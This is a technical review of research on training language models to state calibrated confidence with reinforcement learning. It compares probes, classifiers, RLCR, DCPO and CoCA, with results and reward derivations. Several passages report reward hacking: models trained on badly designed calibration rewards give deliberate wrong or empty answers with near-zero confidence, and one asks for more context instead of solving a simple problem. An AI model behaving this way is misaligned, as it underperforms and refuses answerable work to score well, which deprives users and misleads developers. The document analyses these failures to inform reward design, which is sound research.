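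For language models, a small head on the policy's own hidden states may be enough. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, used a linear probe as the value baseline and refitted it at every training step on recent answers. The probe's accuracy stayed stable as the policy changed. The resulting policy averaged 50.1 on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for PPO with a separate critic the size of the policy. The difference is small, and the probe predicts only one value per question, whereas the critic predicts one for every token. But the result suggests that ordinary task training left enough information in the trunk to predict success, even without gradients from the probe to preserve it.

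## An MIT comparison: a probe on the policy, a separate classifier, and stated confidence

Choi and colleagues' linear probe stayed accurate while training changed the policy. Damani and colleagues at MIT (ICLR 2026) used a probe on a policy that had finished RLVR, and it did much worse. They scored the policy's answers with a linear probe on its last layer, a second full-sized network, and the confidence the policy stated in words. They compared these scores with the stated confidence of another model, which they had trained to be calibrated.

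They call their training method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual RLVR reward and the second is a Brier penalty. An RLCR model has no confidence head, because it writes the score as text through the same token head that writes the answer.

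### Several scores for one policy

All the models in the main comparison started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model. One training set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the necessary ones. The other training set had 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

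The probe was a linear layer on the RLVR policy's final-layer hidden state. The separate classifier was another copy of the base model, fine-tuned to predict whether the policy's answer was correct, given the question and the policy's written solution. Using this classifier required training and running a second model with seven billion parameters. The answer probability was the average probability of the answer's tokens.

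| Score | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA Brier | HotpotQA ECE | Maths AUROC | Maths Brier | Maths ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLVR policy: stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| RLVR policy: answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| RLVR policy: linear probe | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| RLVR policy: separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
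| RLCR model: stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The last row is for a different policy's answers, but the two policies were about equally accurate. RLVR scored 63.0% and RLCR 62.1% on HotpotQA, and they scored 72.9% and 72.7% on maths. Later work disputes whether the calibration term generally reduces accuracy this little.

The RLVR policy stated a confidence above 0.9 for almost every HotpotQA answer. The probe corrected most of this overconfidence, but its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A constant score of 0.63 would have a Brier score of 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23, slightly better than the probe's 0.24. Even the classifier and RLCR improved on a constant by only 0.01 to 0.03. The 95% intervals on the AUROCs are about ±0.04, so the classifier and RLCR both had better AUROCs than the probe, but the data don't show which was better.

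The answer probability ranked the HotpotQA answers better than the other methods did, despite its ECE of 0.36, but it was nearly useless on maths. A developer who needs only a review gate for questions like those in HotpotQA could use it with a suitable threshold, without training anything.

The HotpotQA test questions came with both necessary paragraphs, which made them easier than the training questions. On held-out questions with paragraphs removed, the AUROC was 0.57 for the probe, 0.77 for the classifier and 0.80 for RLCR. The classifier and the RLCR model had probably learned to detect missing evidence, while the probe had not.

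On maths the classifier was clearly ahead of RLCR, and the probe was close behind. On held-out problems from the training collection, the probe's AUROC was 0.72 and RLCR's was 0.73. The RLCR model's analyses of its maths solutions were generic, so Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned a version on 500 solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. After RLCR training, this version matched the classifier's AUROC of 0.78 and had an ECE of 0.08.

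The extra fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### Unfamiliar questions

Every trained score got worse on unfamiliar datasets. For the models trained on HotpotQA, the average AUROC on six other datasets was 0.53 for the probe, 0.58 for the classifier and 0.68 for RLCR, with ECEs of 0.38, 0.24 and 0.21. For the models trained on maths, the average AUROCs on five other datasets were, in the same order, 0.53, 0.55 and 0.60, with ECEs of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.25.

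The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA got 91.3% of questions right on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, but its confidence was much too low, with an ECE of 0.30. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it got 12.1% right and was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.34. No single correction to its scores would fix both errors. The probe did even worse on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.81. Its policy was right 90.8% of the time, so the probe's average score must have been about 0.1.

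When the RLCR model gave several different answers to one HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 1, as they should when only one can be right. On other datasets they often added up to more than 1.

RLCR also improved calibration with other starting models, but the ranking was weaker. On HotpotQA, it lowered ECE relative to RLVR from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. AUROC was only 0.58 for both models.

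*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RLCR's stated confidences on maths problems bunch at the high end and are almost never very low. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, the model learns only from confidence values it happens to write while sampling. If it never writes 0.15, training cannot reward it for doing so. A head doesn't have this limitation, because the gradient of its loss can move its output to any value between 0 and 1.

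### How much the written analysis contributes

Damani and colleagues tested both models with and without a written analysis of uncertainty.

| Model and prompt | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | Tokens per HotpotQA answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR with analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLVR without analysis | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |

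The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Asking the RLVR policy to reflect on its uncertainty helped only a little, while the RLCR model remained fairly well calibrated on HotpotQA without the analysis. However, the RLCR model had written analyses throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model trained without them would do.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained classifiers of three sizes on RLVR solutions, and others on RLCR outputs with the stated confidence deleted. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better when they had the analysis, but at seven billion the two kinds did about equally well. A large enough classifier can apparently find signs of error in the solution itself, which suggests that the separate classifier beat the probe partly because of its size.

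### Capacity and separation

The probe and the classifier differed both in which network they used and in how much of it they could train, so the main comparison doesn't show that a separate network judges a policy better than the policy's own hidden states do. The probe could adjust a few thousand weights on top of a frozen policy, while the classifier started from a different network and could adapt that network to the task. The probe also used only the last layer, which Wang and colleagues found to be worse than the middle layers for detecting hallucinations.

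Other experiments vary these factors separately. Using a more complex head on the same hidden states seems to help little. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tested larger nonlinear probes on Qwen3-8B and found limited gains on strong hidden-state features and generally worse transfer to new datasets. Kale also got the best results from linear probes. Adapting the network helps more. Kapoor and colleagues found that updating its features with low-rank adapters, together with a suitable prompt, was key to good calibration and ranking.

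The effect of separation alone looks small. Ashuach and colleagues used the same type of probe throughout their tests and found that a model's own hidden states helped only on factual questions where the models' results differed. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned whole models and showed them the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness, as well as its own, better than Llama3-70B did. They attributed this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. Capacity is therefore a more likely explanation than separation for most of the gap at MIT.

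RLVR might also have removed information from the policy's hidden states, or made it harder for a linear probe to use. The base model does seem to have such information. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B, the same base model, explained up to 55% of the variation in its accuracy on test questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on an event-forecasting language model was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. A linear probe has also worked well for predicting an RL-trained model's success on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

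An experiment to distinguish the effect of capacity from the effect of using a separate network would fill in the two missing cells below, using the same answers and labels throughout. The numbers are the HotpotQA AUROCs from the MIT comparison.

| What training can change | Starting from the base model | Starting from the RLVR policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear head only | not tested | 0.55 |
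| Head and network | 0.66 | not tested |

If a fine-tuned copy of the RLVR policy also reached about 0.66, the policy's weights would be as good a starting point as the base model's, and the gap would come from capacity. If a linear probe on the frozen base model scored clearly above 0.55 on the same text, RLVR would have made the last layer less useful to the probe. Researchers should choose the best layer separately for each probe, since training may move the information to a different layer. Repeating the four measurements during RLVR would show when any loss occurred.

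Even this would not settle whether a head can safely share a policy's live network. In both fine-tuned cells the judge is a copy, so adapting it leaves the policy's answers unchanged. Settling the question would require a further run in which the head's gradient updates the policy itself, to measure the effect on accuracy.

Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR carries over better to new questions partly because the same model solves the problem and judges the answer. Their comparison can't test this, because RLCR also changes the reward and adds the written analysis.

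### Why RLCR does not reward deliberate errors

A reward for calibration can create an incentive for the policy to answer incorrectly. If the model writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, the confidence is perfectly accurate. A loss on a probe doesn't create this incentive, because it doesn't affect which answers training reinforces.

Suppose an answer is correct with probability p and the model states confidence q. Under RLCR, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

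p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term disappears when q = p, so honest confidence is best for any given answer, and the reward is then p². This rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, one with a 0.3 chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate error earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that giving the likeliest answer with honest confidence earns the most on average, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce this behavior.

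With the Brier term alone, the expected reward at honest confidence is −p(1 − p). A sure error then pays exactly as well as a sure success, and both pay better than any uncertain attempt. The logarithmic score has a similar problem even when the reward includes correctness. Its expected reward at honest confidence is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For a coin flip this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a sure error, at 0, pays more.

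| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier | Brier alone | Correctness + log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When Damani and colleagues trained the RLVR policy further with the Brier term alone, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero and the model gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. They then applied the loss only to the analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was only 0.53. This restriction has a similar purpose to a stop-gradient, since the calibration reward no longer makes some answers more probable than others, but it still lets calibration training change the shared weights.

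They tested the logarithmic version on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with confidence 0. It gave the invalid answer nearly every time with the log score, but predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly with the Brier score.

With the log score, accuracy on HotpotQA was 59.5%, so no such collapse occurred there. But Damani and colleagues trained on questions with missing paragraphs, and they report results for the log-score model only on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence and on other datasets. If the model had collapsed only on questions with missing evidence, those results might not show it.

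### Which confidence rewards are safe

Selective failure of this kind does happen. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study rewards that pay f(q) for a correct answer and g(q) for a wrong one. If the rule is proper, the expected reward at honest confidence is pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), and it rises with p at the rate

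f(p) − g(p).

A small change in stated confidence has almost no effect on expected reward, because honest confidence already maximizes it. A deliberate error therefore never increases expected reward if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. For RLCR, a correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one at stated confidence q, and 2q is never negative. Doubling the Brier penalty changes this difference to 4q − 1, which is negative when q is below 0.25. With that reward, giving up earns more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 0.5. With correctness plus the log score, the two earn the same when the chance of success is about 0.648.

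Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward and measured its accuracy. In their modified HotpotQA, questions are harder when relevant paragraphs are missing. DeepMath is a set of difficult maths problems.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | Ordinary HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 65.7% |
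| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 65.0% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, accuracy on modified HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, compared with the correctness-only reward. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this drop if overall accuracy rises during training. On ordinary HotpotQA, the model was right about 65% of the time, near or above both break-even points, which may be why it kept trying.

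Developers can still use the logarithmic score if they limit its size. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on this score. Tan and colleagues cut the score's weight to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, so that a correct answer earns more than a wrong one at every confidence above 1/203. They then saw no sign of deliberate errors.

The RLCR reward also follows from a simple rule for withholding answers. Suppose a user sees an answer only if its confidence q is at least t. The model scores 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a withheld one. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, a correct answer scores q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2, which is half the RLCR reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the reward this way, with a slightly different scale, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*.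 Tan and colleagues prove that the model still has no incentive to make deliberate errors when some thresholds get more weight than others, so a developer can give more weight to users who need very reliable answers.

Wu and colleagues also used a PPO critic's value at the last token as a confidence score and found it a strong baseline. The critic's loss is not part of the policy's reward, so making the critic's predictions accurate by failing on purpose earns the policy no extra reward.

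The training algorithm can also cancel a well-designed penalty. Wu and colleagues tried putting the threshold in the prompt and penalising errors more at higher thresholds, but the model refused about equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two different rewards, the division removes the size of the gap between them, so a large penalty has the same effect as a small one.

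He and colleagues removed the division and reduced the largest penalties as training went on. When they raised the target accuracy from 10% to 90%, their four-billion-parameter model declined about 49% of questions instead of 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the target. Two other groups, Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, also trained without the division.

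A reward can meet all of Tan and colleagues' conditions and still reduce accuracy in practice. One of their safe rewards gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. On easy DeepMath problems, the model trained with it got 33.1% right, compared with 53.1% for the model trained with the correctness-only reward. At honest confidence (q = p), the expected reward is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), or roughly p²/2 when p is small. An honest attempt at a hard problem therefore receives about half as much reward as under RLCR, which may be too little for the model to learn to solve such problems.

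## DCPO: whether the accuracy and calibration gradients conflict

Tan and colleagues found that a calibration reward can leave a model less accurate even when the reward makes honesty the best strategy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute such losses to conflicting gradients. They argue that in an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy make calibration worse. Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), therefore rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. Other groups have since confirmed that DCPO keeps more accuracy than RLCR, but they have not confirmed that it calibrates better.

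### What GRPO did to confidence

Ma and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems. They sampled eight answers to each problem. If two of the eight are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58.

The model's average confidence, based on its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence with positive calibration error (PCE), a version of ECE that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

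Over the same training, ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. By the published formula, PCE can't be larger than ECE, so the reported PCE is probably an average over only the overconfident answers. If so, it is evidence that those answers became more overconfident, but not that the model's calibration got worse overall. AUROC did get worse, falling from 0.796 to 0.749.

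The model's verbally stated confidence was far too high even before this training. Ni and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, found an average stated confidence of 0.98 with 47% accuracy before GRPO, and 0.97 with 60% accuracy afterwards. ECE fell from 0.51 to 0.34, mainly because accuracy rose while the model stayed overconfident. ECE doesn't fall in this way where accuracy doesn't improve. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with RLVR, its accuracy on other datasets hardly changed, and its ECE on them rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

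A probe can show a different kind of error. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, fitted probes to a seven-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO. The average ECE on maths rose from 0.101 to 0.130, but PCE stayed at about 0.065, so the additional error was underconfidence.

Researchers disagree about why RLVR produces overconfidence. Ma and colleagues argue that maximising accuracy forces the policy to put all its probability on a single correct response. The reward permits this collapse but doesn't require it, because a policy that splits its probability between two correct responses is also perfectly accurate. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trace the problem to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. They trained models to predict random outcomes, such as the results of biological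 experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, removing the division fixed this, and PPO gave well-calibrated predictions. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) instead attributes the overconfidence to the starting model, arguing that RLVR can only reinforce outputs the model already produces, and that these already give the final decision a high probability.

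### The conflict proposition

For a single question, let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence that goes with a response, between 0 and 1. Let a be the average of R over the responses the policy would sample, and c the average of φ. The proposition has three premises:

- The model's confidence is c, an average over the policy's own outputs. Each response has a fixed φ, so training can change c only by changing how probable the responses are.
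- Confidence correlates with correctness, so right responses have a higher φ on average.
- The model is overconfident, so c is greater than a.

Accuracy training makes right responses more probable. Because these have higher confidence, c rises, although calibration needs it to fall. Ma and colleagues express this as an inner product, which is negative when two gradients point in opposing directions. They use the Fisher metric, which measures a change in the weights by its effect on the policy's output probabilities. With a calibration loss ℓ, the inner product of the gradient that raises accuracy and the gradient that lowers ℓ is

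−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ).

In an overconfident model, the loss grows with c, so ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. The covariance is positive by the second premise, so the whole expression is negative.

However, the proof does not account for the change in accuracy as the policy trains. Suppose half of the policy's responses are right, with confidence 0.95, and the other half are wrong, with confidence 0.85. Then the accuracy a is 0.5 and the mean confidence c is 0.9. If training raises the share of right responses to 0.6, c rises to 0.91. The squared calibration error grows from 0.160 to 0.168 if a is held at 0.5, but it falls to 0.096 if a is updated to 0.6.

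Ma and colleagues define the loss as a comparison between c and the policy's current accuracy, but their proof differentiates only c and holds accuracy fixed. With a squared loss, including the change in accuracy makes the inner product

2(c − a) × a(1 − a) × (1 − D),

where D is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. D can't exceed 1, so for an overconfident model this expression is never negative. The conflict therefore exists only when the calibration loss treats accuracy as a fixed target. Such a loss can lower c by making right responses less probable, because those are the ones with high confidence.

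### Where the conflict applies

Damani and colleagues proved that accuracy and calibration agree at the optimum of RLCR's reward, which does not rule out a conflict before training reaches it. Their theorem compares the rewards of different answers and confidences, whereas the proposition describes one small step from an overconfident model. With a squared loss, ∂ℓ/∂c shrinks to zero as c approaches a, so the conflict disappears once the model is calibrated.

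A model that writes its confidence after the answer can also avoid the conflict before then. In the example above, it could write 0.5 after every response, which would correct the average confidence without changing any answer. The harm comes from the part of the calibration gradient that changes which answers the model gives.

The proposition covers only parameters that both objectives change. If a confidence head has its own parameters and sits behind a stop-gradient, the calibration loss can't change the policy and the task reward can't change the head, so the inner product of the two gradients is zero. For this reason, the policy with a separate confidence network in Ni and colleagues' comparison kept GRPO's accuracy of 63.8%.

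If the head's gradient reaches the trunk, the confidence of a given response changes with the weights, which violates the proposition's first premise. The two losses may still conflict in that case, but the proposition doesn't prove that they do.

A stop-gradient gives less protection if the score enters the policy's reward. Wang and colleagues trained a probe alongside the policy, blocked its gradient, and used its scores in the reward. They rewarded the policy when the probe gave higher scores to points in the reasoning that usually led to a right answer than to points that usually did not. Accuracy on maths was 61.8% and ECE was 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for GRPO. When they tried a Brier penalty instead, accuracy traded off against ECE, and none of the penalty weights they tried consistently improved both.

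### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

In DCPO, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker and a number between 0 and 1. The answer earns the usual RLVR reward, and the number earns

−|stated confidence − target|, where

target = ½ × group accuracy + ½ × correctness of this answer.

If six of eight answers are right, the confidence target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. GRPO computes separate advantages for the accuracy and calibration rewards, and a mask applies the first only to the answer tokens and the second only to the confidence tokens. A well-calibrated confidence therefore does not reinforce the answer before it.

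Group accuracy makes the target less noisy, but the absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gets a question right 75% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.875, the more common target, instead of 0.75. At a 25% success rate, it does so by stating 0.125. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach leads to calibrated confidence, but the proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. With a squared difference, the model would maximize its expected reward by stating 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

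The table gives averages over the five maths benchmarks.

| Model and type of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training, stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO, stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| GRPO, token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| RLCR, stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO, stated | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

DCPO's reported drop in ECE, from 0.435 to 0.128, is measured against the untrained model. RLCR achieved nearly the same calibration, so DCPO's main advantage over it is 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The two methods tied at 90.2% on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, so DCPO's lead comes entirely from four competition sets with 30 to 45 problems each. The pattern was similar for a 14-billion-parameter model, however. On code, DCPO averaged 51.5% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for GRPO and 48.2% for RLCR.

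When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two objectives, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. They attribute this to interference between the gradients. But RLCR also combines the objectives in one reward, and its ECE was only 0.139, so interference can't be the whole explanation.

They also trained a classifier to predict whether the GRPO model's answers were correct. Its average AUROC was only 0.575, and they conclude that RLVR significantly distorts the model's internal representation. But the classifier's inputs were token log-probabilities, not hidden states. Ni and colleagues trained the same base model with GRPO on the same problem set, then fitted a small network to its hidden states. That network had an AUROC of 0.872, so the trunk still contained plenty of information about correctness.

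### Separate credit, shared weights

DCPO's mask separates the credit given to answer tokens from the credit given to confidence tokens, but the same weights produce both. An update meant for the stated confidence can therefore also change future answers. Ni and colleagues give this as a reason to use a separate confidence network.

They retested DCPO on Qwen3-8B, as did Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. Fan and colleagues used seven maths test sets and averaged the results of three training runs.

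| Experiment | GRPO accuracy | RLCR accuracy | DCPO accuracy | RLCR ECE | DCPO ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Ni and colleagues | 63.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% | 0.105 | 0.139 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.159 | 0.217 |

DCPO was four to five points more accurate than RLCR in every experiment. Masking may well explain this, but the two methods also use different targets and penalties. The results conflict on whether DCPO matches GRPO's accuracy, and only DCPO's developers found it better calibrated than RLCR.

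Ma and colleagues describe DCPO's stated confidences as balanced and continuous, but Fan and colleagues found that they cluster on a few values. On code, about half the answers had the highest of these values. A developer who wants to send the less certain half of the answers to reviewers would have little room to adjust the threshold.

Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, calculates confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens. It trains this probability with a squared loss against a mixture of group accuracy and individual correctness. CREDO is in effect a confidence head built from two outputs of the token head, and its gradient reaches the trunk. The full method also gives more weight to answers whose outcome differs from the predicted confidence. Without that weighting, a single run reached 72.1% accuracy on maths and 57.2% on code, compared with GRPO averages of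 70.6% and 58.1%. Letting the calibration gradient reach the trunk therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. But CREDO also rewards a written analysis of uncertainty, so these results don't isolate the effect of the gradient.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that joint training can improve both accuracy and calibration. Its reward is based on how well confidence ranks the answers.

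A combined reward can also fail to improve calibration much when the accuracy and calibration gradients don't conflict. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) examined joint GRPO training on long texts with many factual claims. The calibration reward rose mainly because more of the claims were correct, while confidence matched correctness little better than before. The differences in reward between texts depended mostly on their content, which left only a weak signal for learning calibration.

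### CoCA: confidence before the answer

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mask but has the model state its confidence before answering. This confidence is a written form of P(IK), and its target is the group's success rate. The method, CoCA, gives a score after about ten tokens. On maths, RLCR needs about 840 because it writes the answer first.

CoCA's confidence scores generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than a probe's on unfamiliar types of question, but not always on familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths with CoCA and compared it with a probe, a small network on the hidden states of an RLVR model. CoCA had a lower AUROC than the probe on maths (0.71 against 0.84), but a higher one on code (0.72 against 0.62) and factual questions (0.69 against 0.64). CoCA's accuracy on maths was 47.9%, 2.3 points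 below the RLVR model's.

The order of training matters. Li and colleagues trained one model for accuracy first and then only for confidence. In the second stage, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. Given a simple problem about parallel vectors, the model output a confidence of 0.003, followed by a request for more context instead of a solution. Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained with the Brier term alone.

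Stating confidence first may make this failure easier to learn. The model generates its answer after the number, so a low number can itself lead to a refusal. A mask doesn't prevent this, because the number is still in the text the answer depends on. CoCA avoids the collapse by rewarding accuracy throughout training.

Li and colleagues also compared the mask with a single reward for the whole response. The single reward gave higher accuracy on maths (52.8% against 49.9%) and lower ECE (0.09 against 0.12). Ma and colleagues found the opposite when they removed DCPO's separation. On code, accuracy was the same, but the mask gave a much better AUROC (0.74 against 0.52). In this experiment, the mask did not protect accuracy, but it made confidence better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers on a new kind of task.

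### Repair by supervised fine-tuning

Developers can also try to repair confidence after reinforcement learning. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through RL, on seven tasks. For multiple-choice tasks, they took confidence from the probability of the chosen label. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They fine-tuned with cross-entropy on both the tasks and these self-assessments.

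| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After more GRPO instead | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |

Fine-tuning raised AUROC, so it did more than rescale the scores, which Platt scaling could have done. But fine-tuning changed the network too, so we can't tell from this whether the hidden states already contained the extra information. Xie and colleagues also did not test the model from before its original RL training, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from repairing damage done by RL.

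The repair changes the policy, so the choice of training answers matters. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GSM8K's original solutions, its accuracy on that benchmark fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they used correct solutions the model had written itself, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6%.

The repaired scores were also more useful for deciding when to look up documents for trivia questions. Before fine-tuning, most scores were near 0 or 1, so raising the lookup threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only raised the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to 31%. After fine-tuning, the same change raised it from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and gained 95% of the accuracy it would have gained by looking them up for every question. All seven test tasks also appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the scores may be less reliable on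 other tasks.

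## A correctness probe before and after reinforcement learning on Countdown

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested a model both before and after RL, unlike Xie and colleagues. The report is a Stanford course project from June 2026. They used a model with half a billion parameters and repeated only some measurements at 1.5 billion. A simple probe separated right answers from wrong ones better after RL than before. When they used the same probe's score as the reward, accuracy collapsed.

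### The puzzle, the checker and the probe

In Countdown, the model gets three or four small integers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each integer exactly once and equals the target. For example, with 3, 5 and 20 and a target of 35, 20 + 3 × 5 is correct. A program checks the expression exactly and returns 1 if it is correct, 0.1 if it is readable but wrong, and 0 if there is no readable answer.

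Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that had learned the task from worked examples. They trained it for 100 steps on the checker's reward with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. Accuracy on the first answer rose from 29.0% to 55.0%.

The model writes out its reasoning, closes it with a marker and then gives an answer. The probe is a logistic regression on the layer-16 hidden state at that marker, and it predicts whether the answer that follows will be correct. The probe has more information than P(IK) because the reasoning is finished, although the model has not yet written the answer. The main test used 406 problems that were not in the RL training data.

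### What reinforcement learning did to the probe's accuracy

The probe's AUROC was 0.904 before RL and 0.980 after. At random tokens inside the reasoning, it was 0.562 both times, so the signal is concentrated near the end. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.974 after RL.

To check that the probe did more than detect hard problems, Yeung and Ramaswamy also computed AUROC separately within each problem. The average was 0.882 before RL and 0.927 after, so the probe could tell correct attempts from incorrect ones at the same problem, and RL improved this too.

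The probe also worked across checkpoints. Fitted before RL and applied unchanged to the policy after RL, it had an AUROC of 0.953, up from about 0.91 on the old policy. A new probe fitted after RL had an AUROC of 0.982 in the same comparison. More than half of the improvement therefore came without refitting, which means that RL had made right and wrong attempts easier to separate even with the old probe.

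Countdown is a favourable task for a correctness probe. When a model tries out expressions, its own text can show whether one of them hits the target, so the hidden state at the end may only need to record whether the search succeeded. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report a classifier that uses the text alone, so it is unclear how much the hidden state adds. The signal can be much weaker on questions without such a check, as with the MIT probe on Qwen2.5-7B.

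They also don't report a calibration error. The average score came within 0.4 percentage points of the policy's overall accuracy, but so would a constant score equal to that accuracy. The average score on each problem correlated at 0.967 with the share of attempts that were right, which is better evidence.

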